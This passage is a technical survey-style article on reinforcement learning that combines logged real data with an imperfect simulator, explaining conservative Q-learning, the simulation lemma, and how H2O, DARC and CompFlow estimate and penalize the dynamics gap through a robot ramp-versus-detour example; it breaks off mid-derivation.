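# Reinforcement learning from logged real data and an imperfect simulator: penalties that follow the dynamics gap

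## Logged data, an imperfect simulator, and what caution would mean

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Such trials are quick, cheap and safe in a video game, but on a robot, in traffic or in a hospital they are slow and expensive and can injure people. Letting a half-trained program treat patients would be out of the question, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remark in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning without live trials.

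Developers can train a controller without running the real system by using an offline dataset, which is a fixed log of what happened when people or an older controller ran the system, or a simulator. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, describe the flaws of the two as complementary. The log comes from the real system but covers only what was done while it was recorded. The simulator allows almost unlimited trials but simplifies the world, and small errors can add up over a long run until its predictions are completely wrong. Hybrid offline-and-online training learns from both at once. One example is H2O, which Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When to Trust Your Simulator*. Any such method needs a way to determine how much to trust the simulator in different situations.

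### The decision problem

RL theory describes the system as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′, a reward r(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

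The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value V(s) of a state is the average of its Q-values over the policy's actions. True Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected Q-value of the next state and the policy's next action)

An estimate's Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of this equation. Most of the algorithms that matter here alternate between training a neural network to reduce the squared Bellman error on the available transitions and shifting the policy towards actions the network gives high Q-values.

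Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, model the real environment and the simulator as two Markov decision processes that share states, actions, rewards and discounting and differ only in their transition probabilities. The dynamics gap is the difference between these probabilities at a given state and action. It can vary across states and actions. For example, a simulator may model a flat floor well but a slippery slope badly.

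The running example is a robot that has to reach a goal by either a ramp or a detour. The robot chooses once and receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the Q-value of each route is its chance of success.

| Route | Success in the simulator | Success in reality | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% |

The simulator is accurate for the detour but overestimates the ramp's success rate, giving 0.9 when the real rate is 0.5. A policy that maximizes simulated success therefore takes the ramp, even though the detour's real success rate is 0.8, which is 0.3 higher.

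### What goes wrong with a log alone

If the log is long enough, it is sufficient for making this choice, since it contains both routes. The value estimates become unreliable when the log has few attempts at a route. If it records only one ramp attempt, there is an even chance that the attempt succeeded, which would put the ramp's estimated value at 1. If it records none, the network still outputs a value for the ramp, extrapolated from other data.

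Levine and colleagues explain why such errors tend to be overestimates. Training fits the network only at logged actions, but the right-hand side of the Bellman equation uses the Q-value of the current policy's next action, which may not be in the log. Policy improvement then selects the actions with the highest estimates, including those whose errors happen to be large and positive. In ordinary RL, the program tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than predicted, and corrects the estimate. With a fixed log it can't try the action, so the inflated value passes back through the Bellman equation to earlier states at each round of training.

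Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the work of Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to the training objective. The algorithm looks for the Q-function that minimizes

α · (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the logged actions) + ½ · (average squared Bellman error),

with both Q-value averages taken at states in the log. The first average pushes down the values of actions the policy favours, the second pulls up the values of actions the data contain, and where the policy merely copies the log the two cancel. The number α sets the strength.

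At the minimum in the ramp example, if the log is long enough to show the true success rates, each route's Q-value is its success rate minus α · (π/β − 1), where π is the policy's probability of taking the route and β is the route's share of the log. With α = 0.05, a policy that always takes the ramp has a π/β of 10 for that route, and the ramp's value falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Under a policy that always takes the detour, the detour's value is 0.794, just below the true 0.8, while the unused ramp's value rises to 0.55, above its true 0.5. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for tables of Q-values, linear functions and some non-linear ones. For a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy as a whole lies below its true value, but the estimate for an individual action may lie above its true value. They leave a rigorous analysis for deep networks to later work.

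Their measurements fit the theory. On three logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they compared the value each method predicted for its own policy with the policy's actual return. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43 points. A version with only the downward push was too low by 23 to 157 points, an excess the upward pull is meant to prevent. Taking the minimum over an ensemble of 20 networks, a common guard against overestimation, still gave predictions that were too high by about 2,500 to 885,000 points.

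CQL penalizes actions according to how rare they are in the log, even when they are good. Suppose the ramp succeeded with probability 0.9 but made up only 10% of the log. With α = 0.05, an always-ramp policy would get an estimated value of 0.45 and an always-detour policy 0.794, so comparing the estimates would favour the worse policy. CQL's performance also depends on the quality of the log. On a normalized scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it reached 111.0 on a Hopper log that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, and 10.8 on a log of random behaviour. To reduce CQL's pessimism, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step Bellman update with one that uses longer stretches of each logged trajectory, and reports less underestimation and better scores than one-step methods. The method still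 has no data on what happens in places the log never reaches, which is the reason to add a simulator.

Treating the log as accurate means assuming that it records everything the original decision-maker took into account. Linial and colleagues construct a case with two actions, one of which is better in both of two circumstances. The person who produced the data used the better action only in the unfavourable circumstance, and the log does not record which circumstance held. In the log, the better action therefore has a success rate of 1/4 and the worse one 1/3, and more data does not remove the error. The methods that follow mostly assume that this problem does not arise.

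### What goes wrong with a simulator alone

A simulator supplies the missing trials, but the search for high values now exploits the simulator's errors instead of the network's. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that optimizing in a simulator with misestimated physical parameters gives over-optimistic predictions even if the errors average out to zero, and calls this simulation optimization bias. For example, suppose two routes each succeed with probability 0.8, and a simulator independently rates each at 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance. The ratings are right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.9 three times out of four. The chosen route's rating therefore averages 0.85, which is above its true success probability of 0.8.

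How large can the error get? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality by the error in the transition probabilities. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let p be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states in any one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no error in the rewards themselves, the original lemma is

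value error ≤ γp / (1 − γ)²

The squared horizon in the denominator makes this grow very fast. At γ = 0.99 a simulator that misplaces 5% of the probability per step gets a bound of 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Such a bound excludes nothing. Lobel and Parr locate the looseness in the usual proof, which charges a fresh 5% at every step and soon counts more misplaced probability than exists. They track instead how much the real and simulated state distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − p) to the power t, and obtain

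value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

This bound gives 83 in the same case. At 1% misplaced probability it gives 50, half the maximum possible value. It cannot be tightened further, because a two-state system attains it exactly. In one version of that system, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, the system leaks from that state, with probability p per step, into a state that gives no reward. If the real system has the leak and the simulator lacks it, the simulator will produce a steady reward during training that does not exist in reality.

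These are worst cases over all states. Hemo and colleagues use a form of the lemma that is more informative for hybrid methods. It bounds the average value error by a constant times the average transition error, with both averages taken over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment. The simulator's mistake about the ramp therefore doesn't affect the value error of a policy that never takes it. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) refines this by expressing the value error as a discounted sum of one-step errors along real trajectories. Each one-step error is the difference between the simulator and reality in the expected value of the next state, so putting the robot in the wrong place adds no error if that place has the same value as the right one.

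We can't know which states a new policy will visit in reality until we run it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for simulators fitted to data. Its bound has an extra term for the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, because we can use the log to check the simulator only near the data it contains.

Value errors can lead to bad decisions. Lobel and Parr show that, in reality, the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the truly best policy by at most the sum of the two policies' value errors. In the example, the value error is 0 for the detour and 0.4 for the ramp, so the bound is 0.4. The actual loss is 0.3.

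A simulator with a large transition error can still lead to the right choice, but it is not guaranteed to. If the simulator had rated the ramp at 0.7, it would still have been wrong by 0.2 but would have led to the right choice. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that directly transferring the simulator's best policy cannot efficiently reduce the loss below the order of the simulator's error. The same paper gets below that level by using the simulator to learn how to explore and then exploring in the real environment, which is impossible with a fixed log.

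The obvious compromise is to pool the two sources. This often works surprisingly well if someone tunes the proportions, according to Hemo and colleagues, but it is bound to fail when the simulator's bias is severe. In the example, suppose the log holds 100 attempts, with 5 successes in 10 on the ramp and 72 in 90 on the detour. Adding 30 simulated ramp attempts, 27 of them successful, brings the pooled ramp rate to 32 in 40, level with the detour at 0.8. Any more at that success rate make the ramp look better, and there will be thousands more because simulated trials take so little effort to run. The few real failures then barely affect the average, unless the algorithm treats simulated ramp attempts differently from simulated detours.

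### Three things caution could mean

Papers on hybrid training tend to call their methods conservative or pessimistic about the simulator. These words cover three separate properties, and evidence that a method has one of them is not evidence that it has the others.

Caution in the narrowest sense is low valuation, meaning that the algorithm estimates values low where the dynamics gap is large. For the ramp, this would mean an estimate of at most 0.5, which requires subtracting a penalty of at least 0.4 from the simulator's value of 0.9.

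Avoidance means that the trained policy stays away from regions where the simulator is wrong. It depends on how the value estimates compare with one another and hardly at all on their level. A penalty of 0.2 on the ramp alone leaves its estimate at 0.7, still well above the true value, but the policy takes the detour because its estimate is 0.8. A penalty of 0.45 on both routes lowers the estimates to 0.45 for the ramp and 0.35 for the detour. Both are now below their true values, but the policy drives up the ramp. Reporting only conservative Q-values therefore doesn't establish whether the policy avoids these regions. The values also don't fully determine the policy. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depended more on how the algorithm derives a policy from the Q-function, and on how well that policy copes with new states, than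 on the quality of the values.

The most demanding property is safe behaviour once the robot is somewhere the simulator gets wrong. Suppose something shoves the robot halfway up the ramp, so that it must brake, back down or drive on. Subtracting the same penalty from all three options doesn't change their ranking, which comes from a simulator that has the slope wrong. A policy that has learned to avoid the ramp may also have had very little practice on it. CQL alone does not help much here, because it applies its penalty only at logged states, and Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may still meet unfamiliar states in use.

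Levine and colleagues report that a policy trained by imitation, which errs with probability ε on states like those in its training data, can make on the order of H²ε mistakes over H steps, because one mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If it were also trained on the correct actions for the states it reaches by itself, the number would be on the order of Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, this would reduce the number of mistakes from about 100 to about one.

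Average return, the usual measure of success in this literature, is a poor guide to this last property. In the example, a failure scores 0 whether the robot stops short of the goal or tips over the edge, so two policies with the same average return can differ in how often the robot tips over.

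## Estimating where the simulator departs from reality

A penalty can follow the dynamics gap only as well as the algorithm can estimate that gap, and the log is the only evidence about reality. The algorithm could fit a model to the real transitions and compare its predictions with the simulator's. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) avoid modelling either environment. They train two classifiers, networks that estimate whether a piece of experience is real or simulated, and calculate the dynamics ratio from the outputs. They expected this to be easier than predicting next states when a state has many dimensions. In their tests, two methods that learned dynamics models did well on simple simulated robots but poorly on a four-legged one with a 111-dimensional state.

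H2O uses the same pair of classifiers, as does *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025), which extends H2O to several simulators that differ in accuracy and cost.

### From two classifiers to the dynamics ratio

We train two classifiers on a mix of logged and simulated transitions. The transition classifier takes the state, the action and the next state, and outputs the probability that a transition drawn at random from the mix is real. The state-action classifier outputs the same kind of probability from the state and action alone. We train both with the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most, and with enough data their outputs come close to the true probabilities.

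Let the odds be the probability that the transition is real divided by the probability that it is simulated. Bayes' rule then gives

odds(real | s, a, s′) = [P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)] · odds(real | s, a)

The fraction in brackets is the dynamics ratio. The last factor depends on how often each source contains this state and action, and on how much data from each source went into the mix. Dividing by it leaves

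dynamics ratio = odds(real | s, a, s′) / odds(real | s, a)

In the ramp example, we have the log of 100 attempts from the previous section. Suppose the current policy has also made 100 simulated attempts, 90 of them on the ramp. With this much data, we can use counts instead of the classifiers.

| Outcome | Logged | Simulated | Odds given the outcome | Odds given the route alone | Dynamics ratio |
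|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, success | 5 | 81 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Ramp, failure | 5 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 5 |
| Detour, success | 72 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Detour, failure | 18 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The ratios match the true probabilities. Success on the ramp is 0.56 times as likely in reality as in the simulator (0.5/0.9), failure is 5 times as likely (0.5/0.1), and the detour needs no correction.

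The table also shows why the state-action classifier is necessary. With the transition classifier alone, a ramp failure would have odds of 0.56. That is below 1, so the simulator would appear to produce too many failures when it actually produces too few. Both detour outcomes would have odds of 9, although the simulator models the detour perfectly. This happens because the policy drives up the ramp far more often than the drivers in the log did. A change in how often the policy takes the ramp multiplies both classifiers' odds by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

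Eysenbach and colleagues tested the effect of removing the state-action classifier in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. One of the arm's joints works in the simulator but is disabled in the environment that stands in for reality. Policies trained without the classifier did considerably worse.

The classifiers also need the action as input. An earlier method, MATL, used a classifier without it, and Eysenbach and colleagues built a small grid world to show the consequence. In one cell, "up" and "down" have opposite effects in the two environments. A policy that chooses actions at random moves up and down equally often in both, so a classifier without the action as input cannot detect any difference. MATL never solved the task, while the two-classifier method solved it in 80% of trials.

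A network may memorize which transitions are in the log, especially when the log is small, and then give those transitions extreme odds regardless of the dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues counter this by adding random noise to the classifiers' inputs. On the robot arm, their method performed poorly with either too little or too much noise.

They also checked how the estimate behaves when a policy exploits the simulator. For the first 100,000 training steps, they trained the arm's policy on the simulator's ordinary reward and only recorded the average logarithm of the dynamics ratio. This average fell steadily, which suggests that the policy was learning to rely on the joint that does not work in reality. Their full method, DARC, adds the logarithm to the reward.

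### Summarizing the gap at a state and action

The dynamics ratio belongs to a single next state. To decide how far to trust the simulator at a state and action, H2O averages over next states using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. Niu and colleagues define the gap as

u(s, a) = KL(sim‖real) = average of log[P_sim(s′ | s, a) / P_real(s′ | s, a)] over the simulator's next states

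The fraction is the dynamics ratio upside down. For the ramp, the gap is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the detour it is 0. H2O then normalizes these values into gap weights, which determine how it shares out its penalty.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction affects which errors count. KL(sim‖real) averages over simulated outcomes, so it is large when the simulator often produces outcomes that are rare in reality. It is much less sensitive to real outcomes that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the real robot tips over on one detour in 100, the simulated robot never does, and the simulator has the relative frequencies of all other outcomes right. KL(sim‖real) is then −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, less than a thirtieth of the ramp's gap, whereas KL(real‖sim) is infinite. A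 rare accident that the simulator cannot produce would therefore barely increase a penalty proportional to H2O's gap.

Eysenbach and colleagues rule out such cases in their theory by assuming that any transition possible in reality is also possible in the simulator. The simulator may still allow transitions that are impossible in reality. Their method still worked on one task that broke the assumption, where a running robot could bounce off an obstacle that the simulator left out.

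Niu and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, KL(real‖sim). It requires samples of real next states, so they trained an extra network on the log to generate them. They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the standard version as reality and a version with doubled gravity as the imperfect simulator. Average returns on three logs were 7,065, 6,476 and 4,709, against 7,085, 6,813 and 4,707 for the original direction. The change brought no benefit there, but doubled gravity affects the whole run, so the result is weak evidence about rare accidents. Sifaou and Simeone's summary of H2O gives the gap as KL(real‖sim), which is not H2O's default.

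In either direction, the divergence depends on the probabilities of next states but not on their consequences. A simulator that puts the robot on the wrong side of a harmless line can have the same gap as one that puts it on the wrong side of a cliff edge.

### How H2O computes the gap

To calculate the average exactly, H2O would need many simulated next states for the same state and action, but an ordinary simulator run supplies only one. Niu and colleagues therefore draw ten artificial next states from a Gaussian distribution centred on the simulated one, and evaluate the classifiers on each. They give the Gaussian the covariance matrix of the logged states, which describes how much each part of the state varies and how the parts vary together.

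This spread comes from the covariance of logged states, which measures how much the robot's state varies over the whole log. The KL divergence should instead use the simulator's own randomness, which is how much the next state varies once the current state and action are fixed. Suppose speeds in the log have a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, and the simulator moves a robot from 5.0 to 5.1 metres per second in one time step. About a third of the draws will then have a speed below 3.1 or above 7.1, which no robot could reach from 5.0 in a small fraction of a second. In MuJoCo, the physics engine behind HalfCheetah, the true spread is zero unless someone adds noise, because the same state and action always lead to the same next state.

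The classifiers were trained on data with no such jumps, so they extrapolate on most of the draws. The result is better understood as a score for how closely the neighbourhood of a transition resembles simulated data, according to the classifiers, than as an estimate of the divergence in nats. Niu and colleagues call the shortcut simple but highly effective, based on how well the trained policies perform, and list gap measures that don't need such an approximation as future work.

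H2O also limits the size of the gap. Each classifier network produces two scores, one for "real" and one for "simulated", and their difference is the log-odds. H2O applies 2 · tanh to the transition classifier's scores, which smoothly squeezes them into the range from −2 to 2. It then adds the state-action classifier's scores, so that the transition classifier only has to learn what the next state contributes. The added scores cancel when H2O divides one set of odds by the other.

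The logarithm of the dynamics ratio is now the difference between two numbers that each lie between −2 and 2, so it must lie between −4 and 4. The ratio can range from about 0.018 to 55, which easily includes both ramp ratios. But if the simulated robot drives through a wall that exists in reality, the transition can score no higher than one that is only 55 times more likely in the simulator than in reality.

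H2O also caps the gap as a whole at 10. The effect of this cap depends on how the ten draws are combined, which Niu and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, they average over the draws. An average cannot exceed 4, so the cap would never take effect. In the appendix, their formula adds up the ten logarithms without dividing by ten. That sum could reach 40, and the cap would take effect once the average exceeded 1 nat.

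The factor of ten alone would not change the weights, because it cancels when H2O normalizes the gaps. The cutoff would matter, since a transition with an average of 1 nat and one with an average of 4 would get the same weight. H2O would still distinguish the ramp from the detour, but not a serious error from an extreme one.

H2O also sets a lower limit of practically zero on the estimated gap. An estimate from ten draws can be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. When the estimate is negative, the limit makes H2O treat the simulator as accurate at that point.

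### A test with an error that grows with speed

Niu and colleagues tested the gap estimate on a version of HalfCheetah with a known simulator error. The simulator adds an offset to the robot's actions, and the offset grows in size with forward speed, from −0.05 to −0.20. Since the robot earns reward for running fast, the simulator is most wrong in the states with the highest values. The estimate therefore has to identify the same states that the policy is trained to reach.

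They plotted the estimated gap and the Q-value of each simulated transition in a batch after 1, 20, 200 and 500 epochs, or rounds, of training. They reported that the estimate reflected the larger gaps at high speed later in training. In the early rounds, a penalty based on it would have had little connection with the simulator's real errors. Part of the delay may come from the policy, because a robot that cannot yet run fast produces few examples of the largest offsets. H2O recalculates the gap for every batch, so early mistakes don't stay attached to old transitions, but they can still influence which behaviour the policy learns first and therefore which states it later explores.

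The test also doesn't show whether the estimate reflected simulator error or rarity in the log. Fast running may be both badly simulated and rare in the log, and a classifier can rate a transition as more likely to be simulated because it is rare in the log. Separating the two explanations would require a second test in which fast running is equally rare but the simulator is accurate.

### Deterministic dynamics

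The dynamics ratio works well for the ramp because success and failure are possible in both environments. Many physical simulators are close to deterministic, and the ratio fails for these. If the simulator always puts the robot at 1.00 metres and reality always puts it at 1.01, the real probability of the simulated position is zero. Hemo and colleagues point out that the ratio tends to zero or infinity when both environments are deterministic. The KL divergence is then infinite whether the error is one centimetre or two metres.

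Random noise makes the divergence finite, but its size then depends on the amount of noise. If both environments add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and their average positions differ by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). A one-centimetre error gives 0.5 nats when σ is one centimetre and 0.005 nats when σ is ten centimetres. When σ is one centimetre, a two-metre error gives 20,000 nats, far above the largest value H2O can measure.

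Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it requires the simulator to be random enough. They suggest adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators.

In practice the classifiers produce finite estimates, because a network's output changes gradually with its input and H2O limits the scores. This can be useful. If the offsets in the speed test were fixed shifts, as the listed values suggest, the exact divergence would have been infinite at both −0.05 and −0.20, and the estimate could rise with speed only because larger shifts are easier for a network to detect. How steeply it rises depends on the network, its training and the noise in its inputs, so the same simulator error could produce a different estimate in another training run.

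### States and actions missing from the log

If the log contains no attempt on the ramp, the odds that a ramp transition is real are zero, whether or not they are conditioned on the next state. The dynamics ratio divides one of these odds by the other, so it becomes 0/0, and more simulated data cannot determine its value.

A single attempt is not much better, because the success rate on the real ramp, estimated by counting, is then either 1 or 0. With logarithms limited to between −4 and 4, the estimated gap is 0.31 if the attempt succeeded and 3.4 if it failed, compared with a true gap of 0.37.

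Where there is no real data, neural network classifiers extrapolate from nearby examples, and the dynamics gap they estimate can be too large or too small. All the training examples there are simulated, so the loss keeps falling as the classifiers become more certain that the examples are simulated. If the transition classifier becomes more certain than the state-action classifier, the difference is counted as a dynamics gap, even if the simulator is accurate. If both become equally certain, the estimated gap is zero, even if the simulator is badly wrong. A method that relies only on this estimate may therefore happen to be cautious where real data is missing, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

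The most serious limit on the approach is that the simulator can't be checked where the log has no data, even though the policy depends entirely on the simulator there. The gap is easy to estimate where the log is dense, but the simulator adds little in those regions.

The original DARC was less exposed to this problem because it periodically ran the current policy in the real environment, collecting one real transition for every ten simulated ones. This kept adding real data from the states that policy visited. Hybrid training with a fixed log adopted DARC's classifiers but collects no new real data.

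Niu and colleagues tested H2O with smaller logs on HalfCheetah with doubled gravity. They kept the simulated data at a million transitions and reduced the log from 100,000 transitions to 10,000. H2O's return hardly changed between 90,000 and 60,000 logged transitions. With more than 50,000, it stayed above the return of CQL, which learns from the log alone. They warn that H2O may do worse than CQL with 40,000 or fewer. They conclude that H2O needs a reasonable amount of real data to estimate the gap reliably.

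That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured returns, not the accuracy of the gap estimates. Shrinking a log is also a milder test than removing every example of one kind of situation, which would be closer to the untried ramp.

### Measuring distance instead of odds

When the dynamics are deterministic, developers can measure the gap more directly. They can set the simulator to a logged state, apply the logged action and measure how far the simulated next state is from the real one. The error is in the state's own units, such as centimetres for position. Hemo and colleagues generate simulated next states this way for a different purpose, and note that MuJoCo and many other physics simulators are easy to reset to a chosen state. The comparison works only for states and actions in the log, so estimating the gap anywhere else still requires a model.

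*Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides such a model, called CompFlow. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as part of an emerging line of work, since most research on flows in RL concerns policies and value estimates. CompFlow reverses the roles in H2O, because its log comes from an environment with the wrong dynamics and the algorithm can run a limited number of trials in the right one. Both settings still combine plentiful, inaccurate data with scarce, accurate data. In hybrid training, the simulator would supply the inaccurate data and the log would supply the accurate data.

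Flow matching trains a network to move random points until they are distributed like the data. In training, the algorithm pairs a random starting point with a real example, picks a position on the straight line between them, and teaches the network the direction and distance from one end of the line to the other. CompFlow chains two of these flows. One turns random noise into next states that follow the plentiful source's dynamics. The other moves those next states to where the accurate source would put them, and the distance they travel is the estimated gap:

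gap(s, a) = square root of the average squared distance moved by the correcting flow

This distance is meaningful only if the correcting flow moves points no further than necessary. CompFlow therefore pairs its training examples by optimal transport, which minimizes the total squared distance within pairs. The smallest achievable root-mean-square distance between paired points is called the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

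The same continuous state and action almost never occur twice, so no single state-action pair has a set of next states to pair up. Kong and colleagues therefore add a cost for pairing transitions with different starting states or actions. They show that the estimate approaches the true Wasserstein distance as this cost and the batch size grow without limit, provided both sets of transitions contain the same states and actions. To meet that condition, they take states and actions from the accurate source and use the already trained flow to generate the next states under the plentiful source's dynamics.

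They criticize an earlier transport-based method because it compares whole transitions, including the state and action, and so does not isolate the dynamics. The transition classifier has the same fault when used on its own.

The Wasserstein distance stays finite when two deterministic environments disagree, and grows with the size of the disagreement. If the simulator puts the robot at 1.00 metres, the distance is 0.01 metres when the real position is 1.01 and 2 metres when it is 3.00. On the ramp, the simulator overestimates the probability of success by 0.4. If a failed robot ends up 5 metres from the goal, the Wasserstein distance is the square root of 0.4 · 5², or about 3.2 metres.

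These numbers depend on how one measures states. A robot's state combines positions, angles and speeds, and expressing an angle in degrees instead of radians would make errors in that angle count for much more. Like the KL divergence, the measure also does not account for the consequences of an error, so an error of one centimetre counts the same at the edge of the ramp as in the middle of the floor.

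To estimate the gap, CompFlow starts from the plentiful source's flow. Kong and colleagues show that this predicts held-out transitions from the accurate environment considerably better than training a flow from pure noise. In their theory, CompFlow has a tighter error bound exactly when the plentiful source's next states are closer than random noise to the accurate environment's next states. Across 27 simulated robot tasks, their complete method had an average return of 2,193, compared with 1,783 for H2O.

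That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap estimate, because CompFlow also discards high-gap data, imitates logged actions and explores differently. H2O was also used outside the setting it was designed for. No experiment compares both estimates with a known true gap.

CompFlow deals with missing data by collecting more. It gives the policy a bonus for trying states and actions where the estimated gap is large, then uses the transitions from those trials to correct the estimate. A fixed log doesn't allow new trials. The correcting flow would still produce a distance for the untried ramp, but it would be extrapolated from other states and actions, like the classifiers' odds.

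## Penalties on the reward

The oldest way to use an estimate of the dynamics gap is to lower the reward of simulated transitions that look unrealistic and leave the rest of the training unchanged. A Q-value adds up future rewards, so a penalty at one step also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to it. If driving up the ramp lowers the reward, for example, the robot learns to turn away before reaching it.

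Eysenbach and colleagues cite methods going back to 2012 that modified the reward for this purpose without a theory of how large the change should be. DARC's correction comes from such a theory.

### Deriving DARC's correction

The derivation compares whole trajectories. It first defines the trajectories we would like to see in reality, giving each a probability that grows with its total reward:

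wanted(trajectory) ∝ P(first state) · product of P_real(s′ | s, a) · exp(total reward)

A policy running in the simulator produces trajectories with probability

simulated(trajectory) = P(first state) · product of P_sim(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

DARC looks for the policy that minimizes KL(simulated‖wanted), which is the average of log(simulated/wanted) over simulated trajectories. The first-state terms cancel, and the logarithm turns the products into sums. Minimizing the divergence is then the same as maximizing the average over simulated trajectories of

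sum over steps of [ r(s, a) + log(P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)) − log π(a | s) ]

The first term is the ordinary reward. The second, the logarithm of the dynamics ratio, is computed from the two classifiers and is zero wherever the simulator is correct. The third averages to the policy's entropy, a standard bonus for varied behaviour.

On the ramp, a simulated success now earns 1 + ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.41 and a simulated failure earns 0 + ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. The failure earns more because the simulator produces too few of them. The policy can't choose the outcome, only the route, so the average is what matters:

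0.9 · 0.41 + 0.1 · 1.61 = 0.53

The average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence, so the ramp's simulated value of 0.9 drops by its gap of 0.37, to 0.53. The detour's value stays at 0.8, so the policy takes the detour if we ignore the entropy bonus.

The corrected value of 0.53 is still slightly above the ramp's true value of 0.5, so DARC avoids the ramp here without giving it a low value. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the corrected return is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average of exp(return) in reality, which gives more weight to good outcomes than the average return does. For the ramp, this quantity is ln(0.5 · e + 0.5) = 0.62. With exact ratios, then, no simulator could raise the ramp's corrected value above 0.62, however optimistic it was.

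This protection depends on the scale of the rewards, because the penalty is in nats and does not grow with the reward. If the reward for reaching the goal were 10 instead of 1, the corrected values would be 9 − 0.37 = 8.63 for the ramp and 8 for the detour, and the policy would take the ramp, whose true value is 5. The policy switches to the ramp once the goal reward exceeds about 3.7. Later methods multiply the penalty by a weight that someone has to choose.

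The entropy bonus also weakens the correction. With the bonus at full weight, as in the derivation, the best policy chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(corrected value), so it would take the ramp 43% of the time, compared with 52% without the correction. In practice, algorithms give the bonus its own weight, and with a small weight the policy almost always takes the detour.

### Evidence that the policy avoids the gap

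On the robot arm with the disabled joint, Eysenbach and colleagues switched the correction on after the first 100,000 steps. The average log-ratio had been falling, but it then began to rise and reached zero after about a million steps. By then the classifiers could no longer distinguish the policy's simulated transitions from real ones. The policy's reward in the real environment started to improve only after the correction was switched on. This is direct evidence that the policy learned to avoid transitions where the simulator differs from reality, although DARC was still collecting real transitions.

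They also tested a simulated humanoid with the task reward set to zero, so the correction was the only learning signal. Simulated episodes always lasted 300 steps, while episodes in the real environment ended when the robot fell. The robot trained with the correction stayed on its feet for nearly the whole episode, while policies trained on the zero reward alone fell immediately. The correction penalized falling in the simulator, where falling otherwise had no consequences. No episode started with the robot in the middle of a fall, so the experiment gives little evidence about recovery from states the simulator gets wrong.

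### Policies that must do well in both environments

DARC's policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal in reality if the best real policy also does well in the simulator. The guarantee assumes that this best policy's expected returns in the two environments differ by at most 2R√(ε/2), where R is the largest possible return, including the entropy bonus, and ε is a limit on the total gap along a trajectory. DARC's policy then falls short of the best one by at most 4R√(ε/2). The assumption allows other policies to do well in the simulator but fail in reality.

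The proof needs the stronger assumption that the best real policy has a total gap below ε. The supporting lemma shows that a small gap implies similar returns, but the converse is false. For example, suppose the detour ends to the left of the goal in the simulator and to the right of it in reality, with the same reward. The returns agree, but the gap is large and DARC penalizes the detour heavily. The guarantee therefore requires a best real policy that mostly stays where the simulator's transitions are accurate.

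Without such a policy, the correction can make matters worse. Suppose the simulator underrates the detour, giving it a success rate of 0.1 when the real rate is 0.8. The gap is

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.15 nats,

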